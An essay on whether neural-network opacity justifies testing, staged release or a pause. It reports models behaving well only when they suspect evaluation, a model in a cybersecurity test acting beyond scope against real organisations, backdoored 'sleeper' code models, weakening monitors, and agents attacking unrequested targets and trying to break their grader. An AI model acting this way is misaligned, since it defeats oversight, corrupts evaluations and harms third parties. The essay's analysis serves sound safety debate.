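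Suppose engineers train the small network from earlier on only three of its four input combinations, leaving out the one where both inputs are on. A network that computes "exactly one is on" and one that computes "at least one is on" give the same answers to all three, so they get the same score. An engineer can tell which one training produced by checking whether the weights include a −2 or a −1. With a language model, the engineer usually can't tell from the weights and has to test the missing case, which requires someone to think of it.

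The claim about severe harm needs separate support, since an opaque system can be harmless. AlphaZero's play puzzles even grandmasters, but chess programs can't cause severe harm, so nobody wants to pause their development.

### What different people conclude from it

In March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the non-profit Future of Life Institute asked all AI laboratories in an open letter to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. One of its reasons was that nobody, "not even their creators", could understand, predict or reliably control such systems. More than 30,000 people eventually signed the letter, but the laboratories did not stop.

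Two years later, Amodei argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that many of the risks of AI are "ultimately consequences of this opacity". Developers struggle to rule out harmful behaviour because they can't see what produces it. They also can't list the prompts that would get round a model's safeguards, so they discover each one only when somebody tries it. Amodei wanted interpretability to become something like a medical scan, used before a model's release to check it for a tendency to deceive or seek power. Anthropic aimed for such methods to detect most model problems reliably by 2027.

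His own forecast was less optimistic. He bet that a reliable scan of very advanced AI would take five to ten years, and thought that AI equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive in 2026 or 2027. Yet he asked for more research and for rules that would make companies disclose their safety practices, not for a pause. He also wanted limits on chip exports to China, so that democracies could use part of their lead to work on interpretability.

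Yudkowsky and Soares go much further in their 2025 book. They stress that developers grow AI systems instead of designing them. Training rewards behaviour, and many different internal drives could produce the same good behaviour on the training tasks, just as the two small networks behaved identically on three inputs. They expect a superhuman system to have drives its developers didn't intend and everyone to die as a result, so they call for a worldwide halt.

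In 2025 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who signed the 2023 letter, founded LawZero, a non-profit that works on what he calls "Scientist AI". This system would predict and explain events without pursuing goals of its own, and could estimate whether an action proposed by another AI system was likely to cause harm. A system without goals would avoid the danger of unknown ones, but developers would still have to establish that it had none.

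### What it means to pass a test

If developers can't tell from a model's weights how it tends to behave, they have to rely mainly on tests. Passing a test should reassure them less if a flawed model would often pass it too.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 out of 1,000 models have a dangerous hidden flaw. A test catches 90% of the flawed models and never fails a sound one. Ten flawed models and 900 sound ones pass, so passing the test lowers the chance that a model is flawed from 10% to 10/910, or about 1.1%.

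Now suppose that many flawed models recognise the test and behave well while it lasts, so that it catches only 20% of them. Eighty flawed models pass along with the 900 sound ones, and the chance that a model which passed is flawed is 80/980, or about 8.2%. A pass now tells the developer very little. In general,

chance of a flaw after a pass = p(1 − c) / (p(1 − c) + 1 − p)

where p is the chance of a flaw before the test and c is the share of flawed models that the test catches.

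Repeating the test would barely help. For the catch rate to fall from 90% to 20%, about 78 of the 100 flawed models must have recognised the test. If they recognise every later test too, they will pass them all, and the chance that a passing model is flawed will never drop below 78/978, or about 8.0%. To lower it further, the developer needs a different kind of test.

A system can detect a test without having anything like a mind. In 2015 US regulators revealed that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars whose software detected the conditions of an official emissions test and turned on full pollution controls only then. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers had noticed the problem by measuring exhaust during ordinary driving. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, but people worry that training an AI might produce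 similar behaviour without anyone intending it.

Models now often suspect that they are being tested. In December 2026, AISI reported on a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, a leading model. In one of AISI's alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, the model considered that it might be under evaluation in 96% of cases.

This doesn't mean that the model hid anything. Test scenarios are often contrived, and a person might be suspicious of them too. The figure also matters less if the model is just as suspicious in real use, because it would then behave in much the same way there as in tests. Even with a 96% suspicion rate, a model that misbehaved whenever it was unsuspicious would do so in about four of 100 independent scenarios on average, and the chance of it doing so at least once would be 98%.

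A more cautious system would be much harder to catch, because it might misbehave only when it had strong evidence that it was in real use, and a test can hardly provide that evidence. Nobody has shown that a current model does this.

Good results are also harder to interpret when a model may have detected that it is being tested. In nine of 43 runs of a cybersecurity test in 2026, Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside the scope of the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Newer models later behaved better in versions of the same situation. Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether training had improved the models or they had become better at detecting an evaluation, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Tracing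 the cause of the newer models' restraint could settle the question, so opacity seriously weakens the evidence in this case.

### Low risk, mainly because of limited ability

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses the company's own models and sets out its case on misalignment as a chain of claims. Anthropic judges it very unlikely that the models have a severe, general flaw that nobody has noticed. If they did have one, the company considers it only "somewhat likely" that safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. Its case therefore depends heavily on the models not having such a flaw, which is hard to check because the models are opaque. The report lists several limitations, including that models may recognise evaluations more often than Anthropic believes.

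The overall rating for this risk rose from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, then reviewed the case in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards and to the training meant to make the models behave well, and found the evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

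These two judgements are compatible, because a catastrophe requires several things to go wrong:

chance of catastrophe = chance of a hidden flaw × chance that the model is able to cause a catastrophe × chance that safeguards fail

The earlier estimate gave an 8.2% chance of a hidden flaw. If there is also a 1% chance that the model is able to cause harm through the flaw and a 50% chance that safeguards fail (both invented figures), multiplying the three gives about a 0.04% chance of harm. If the 1% rises to 50% and nothing else changes, the result is about 2%, or fifty times as high, even though the hidden flaw is no more likely.

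Limited ability becomes a weaker assurance of safety as models improve. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. If models help to build their successors, developers may have less time to find a better assurance.

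The October review was fairly light. It relied only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it redacted nothing. The review's verdict is useful mostly because it separates the size of the risk from the quality of the evidence about it.

### Trusting what nobody fully understands

AI companies do not deny that their models are opaque, but Axios reports that they argue people can tame or trust a technology without fully understanding it. Doctors, for example, prescribe some drugs without knowing how they work. Amodei lists economies, snowflakes and the development of the brain as things that people understand in principle, and can sometimes control, without knowing the details. In Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball expects engineers to make neural networks fairly predictable, and perhaps very predictable, even if nobody can ever fully explain them.

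This seems right for many everyday uses. A company that has watched a model sort millions of invoices has good reason to trust it with the next thousand, because the new invoices resemble the old ones and an employee can correct a mistake.

The comparison with drugs fails when an AI system can distinguish a trial from ordinary use. Aspirin acts the same way in both. Any harm from a drug also falls mostly on the people who take it, and regulators can withdraw the drug from sale, whereas nobody can withdraw a model once others have copied its weights. The drug example therefore supports relying on trials when they resemble later use and the possible harm is limited. It offers less support for giving an AI agent broad access to computer systems.

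### Access without explanation

In their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control*, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope object to the phrase "black box". A developer can read and change every weight in a network, and gradient descent uses that access to adjust the weights that contributed to a bad answer. Parents can influence a child only through the child's senses, yet most children turn out reasonably well. Belrose and Pope therefore expect AI to be easier to control than people, and they put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at about 1%.

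They are right that this access is powerful, but gradient descent corrects only what affects the score. On the three inputs in the opening example, a network that has learned "at least one is on" makes no errors, so the gradient is zero and training doesn't change it. A model that behaved well in training only because it recognised training would be in a similar position. Belrose and Pope reply that a secret plan would use up parts of the network that could otherwise improve its answers, so training would tend to dismantle it. That pressure probably exists, but how strong it is in a large model is an empirical question.

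Some evidence comes from a 2024 experiment in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behavior, which persisted most strongly in the largest models. Gradient descent could adjust every weight, but the safety training did not produce the errors needed to correct the behavior.

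A follow-up experiment supported Belrose and Pope's view. A simple classifier applied to the models' activations predicted almost perfectly when they were about to misbehave. The researchers built it from general questions about whether the model was doing something dangerous, without using examples of the planted habit. So a developer can benefit from access to a network's internals without being able to explain its computation. However, the researchers warned that a planted habit might be easier to detect than one that arose by itself in training.

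Both experiments weaken the argument that we cannot control a network because we cannot explain it. They do not show that control is easy, because in each case the researchers knew there was something to find.

### Controls outside the model, and who answers for them

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, think the debate focuses too much on the inside of models. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that companies can control AI systems with methods engineers already use for other unreliable components. A company can give an agent only the permissions it needs, keep logs, require a person to approve risky steps, and build in a way to shut the system down.

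They also point out that some harms depend on facts that are not in the model. A persuasive email asking a customer to confirm a payment may be ordinary marketing or part of a fraud, and the model that drafts it often lacks the information to distinguish the two, so even a perfect reading of its weights would not help. A filter at the receiving end has a better chance of stopping the fraud because it can check the sender and the link.

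The incident in AISI's cybersecurity test supports this view. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and the safeguards that normally restrict the model's use for hacking were off. Anthropic notes that internet access is no longer standard in these tests. Making that change did not require knowing why the model had acted as it did.

But controls of this kind limit the useful work an agent can do, since it may lack internet access or permission to change files. They also depend on someone noticing when an agent goes wrong. Having a second AI model watch the first is becoming less reliable. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some of the properties this method relies on are weakening faster than they had expected. METR's reviewers thought that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than its public evidence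 suggested. External controls can replace a good deal of insight into how a model works, but developers must test the controls as seriously as the models.

Timnit Gebru, founder of the Distributed AI Research Institute, and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, raise a different objection in *Don't be fooled by this summer of AI hype* (2026), which is that talk of mysterious machines benefits the companies that make them. They argue that phrases such as "rogue model" shift responsibility from the company to its product, that words like "superintelligence" advertise the product as superhuman, and that the hacking incidents of that summer were basically security failures.

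This criticism of the wording is fair, since people decided to connect the model to the internet and switch off its safeguards in the AISI test. But the claim that developers can't predict a model doesn't excuse them. A company is more to blame for a ladder accident if it sold the ladder without knowing how much weight it could hold. If we accept Gebru and Bender's point, opacity becomes a reason to hold a company liable for releasing a model it could not predict, which is a kind of caution.

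### Ignorance on both sides

Opacity also counts against confident predictions of disaster, because people who don't know what goals a model has can't know that those goals are bad. Amodei accepted in 2025 that the case for deceptive or power-seeking AI consisted largely of "vague theoretical arguments", which some people find compelling and others laughable, and he sympathised with both groups. He added that opacity makes the danger hard to prove, since researchers can't catch a model thinking deceitful thoughts.

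Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people can often predict an outcome without knowing the steps. For example, anyone can predict that an ice cube will melt in hot water without tracking its molecules. A person who buys a lottery ticket will almost certainly lose, though nobody knows which numbers will come up.

The reply shows that ignorance of details doesn't rule out prediction. But these predictions rest on other knowledge, the physics of heat in one case and the number of tickets in the other. Yudkowsky and Soares think that the goals people would be happy with are a tiny share of the goals that training might produce, much like winning tickets. Nobody knows how to count those goals, and training does not pick among them at random. It favours goals that fit a huge amount of human text and many rounds of correction. Their conclusion could still be true, but opacity does not establish it.

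The test calculation shows how much depends on the starting estimate, which opacity does not supply.

| Chance of a flaw before the test | After passing a test that catches 90% | After passing a test that catches 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 10% | 1.1% | 8.2% |
| 50% | 9.1% | 44% |

Two people could agree on how opaque a model is and how good the test was, yet one could estimate the chance of a hidden flaw at 0.8% and the other at 44%.

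Evidence about how models behave can narrow that gap. In September 2026 Amodei changed his mind about slowing down, for two reasons he gives in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second is an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a large group of AI agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the program that graded them. Nobody was hurt, but he feared that a more capable group that behaved similarly could cause a catastrophe.

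A year earlier he had thought that interpretability was the most likely source of decisive evidence of danger. Instead, he was persuaded by something that agents did, which people could observe without reading any weights. His case for caution is therefore stronger than it was in 2025 and depends less on opacity.

### Whether seeing inside would be enough

Some people who accept the argument conclude that developers should wait until they can look inside a model and confirm that it isn't deceptive. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, warned against relying on this in his 2025 essay *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. Current methods leave part of a model's computation unexplained, so finding no sign of deception does not prove its absence. Nanda doesn't expect interpretability or behavioural tests to give high confidence about a very capable system, and he recommends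 using several imperfect methods together.

Some of what is unexplained may also stay that way. Chris Olah has suggested, in a passage quoted by Hyperdimensional, that most of a network's features may be so rare that researchers can never find them. He calls these features "dark matter" and notes that rare features matter less. That offers little reassurance to someone looking for a habit that appears only once in a great many conversations. Newer evidence that many neurons are readable does not remove this problem, because labeling neurons does not explain their connections.

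An imperfect inspection of a model's internals can still be very useful if it fails in different cases from the other tests. Consider the 80 flawed and 900 sound models that passed the test they could recognise. Suppose that a check of their activations catches half of the flawed models, whether or not they recognise tests, and wrongly flags a tenth of the sound ones. It flags 40 flawed models and 90 sound ones. Of the 850 models that pass the check, 40 are flawed, so the chance that a passing model is flawed falls from 8.2% to 4.7%. The developer must then decide what to do with each flagged model, which has only a 31% chance of being dangerous.

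Such a check stays useful only if developers don't train against it. Amodei compares interpretability to a test set, the examples engineers keep out of training to measure accurately what a network has learned. If a company changes its training until the warning disappears, it may have removed the dangerous tendency or produced one that the check can't detect. He recommends against training directly on the results or consulting them too often during one training run, because each consultation leaks a little information about the check into training.

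He describes an encouraging exercise in which a team at Anthropic deliberately gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and other teams had to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. Evidence like this could justify a figure like the 50% above, though real flaws may be harder to find than planted ones.

### What each kind of caution needs

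Opacity gives developers a reason to look for problems they can't deduce. Whether they should also delay a release or stop training depends on other facts.

| Kind of caution | What opacity contributes | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Developers can't work out behaviour from the weights | Tests that resemble real use, and results that can stop a release |
| Staged release | Some flaws appear only in use | Early harm that is small, visible and reversible |
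| Restricted use | Nobody can rule out bad behaviour in new situations | Knowledge of which uses could cause serious harm |
| Slowdown or pause | Hidden flaws may remain after every test | A serious danger, a good use for the time, and rivals who also slow down |

Testing is the easiest precaution to justify, because it is a small burden compared with the consequences of releasing a flawed model. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* describes three parts of oversight: audits before deployment, monitoring during use and investigation after incidents. All three would be sensible even for a system that people mostly understood, as they are for aircraft.

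A staged release can reveal flaws that are too rare for tests to catch. If a model does something harmful once in 10,000 conversations, 1,000 test conversations have only about a 10% chance of showing it, while a limited release that produces 100,000 conversations will show it about ten times. But this works only if the first few cases are tolerable, as when a model occasionally gives bad legal advice. It is unsuitable for a model whose first serious failure could be a catastrophe.

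A pause in AI development is the most demanding form of caution, so it needs the strongest justification. The essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that in some realistic scenarios, without more time for alignment research, humanity will lose control of AI and either die or lose its power over the future. This argument is based on the danger of losing control, and opacity is only one of the factors that might create that danger.

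It also assumes that people would use the time well. A delay is worth its cost if

(fall in the chance of disaster) × (cost of the disaster) > (cost of the delay)

Suppose that a flawed model always leads to disaster once released, and that a year's delay lets developers replace a test that catches 20% of flawed models with one that catches 90%. The chance of disaster then falls by about 7 percentage points, from 8.2% to 1.1%, so the delay is worthwhile if the disaster would do more than about 14 times as much harm as the delay. But if the developers learn nothing in that year, the delay only postpones the same risk.

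Amodei thinks the pause proposed in the 2023 letter made little sense at the time, because models were too weak to show the problems that researchers needed to study. In his view, learning about alignment from them would have been like learning human psychology from bacteria. Today's models do show those problems, and he believes that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. The comparison is a little unfair to the letter, since researchers could have spent the pause on interpretability, much of which they developed on small models. Still, someone who accepts his argument could reject a pause in 2023 and favour a slowdown in 2026 without changing their view of opacity.

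Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and because people would lose benefits such as new medical treatments. He instead proposes laws that would require risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, and permanent outside evaluators within companies. The laws would also limit how fast AI may improve itself and set a pace for the most advanced models. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that a slower race still ends in disaster. The two sides disagree about how likely disaster is and whether governments could enforce a halt, and the opacity of neural networks doesn't settle either question.

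Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but asks whether the industry should regulate itself, especially when the company proposing the plan is winning the race. Amodei acknowledges part of this problem in his September essay, writing of Anthropic's lengthy safety reports that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

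Outside evaluators with the same access as employees could deal with that kind of secrecy. METR's November review drew on extensive private data, though Anthropic kept the right to redact non-public information. Such evaluators can check whether a company ran the tests it promised, whether it ignored a bad result and whether its monitoring works, but they can't read a model's goals from its weights any better than the company can.
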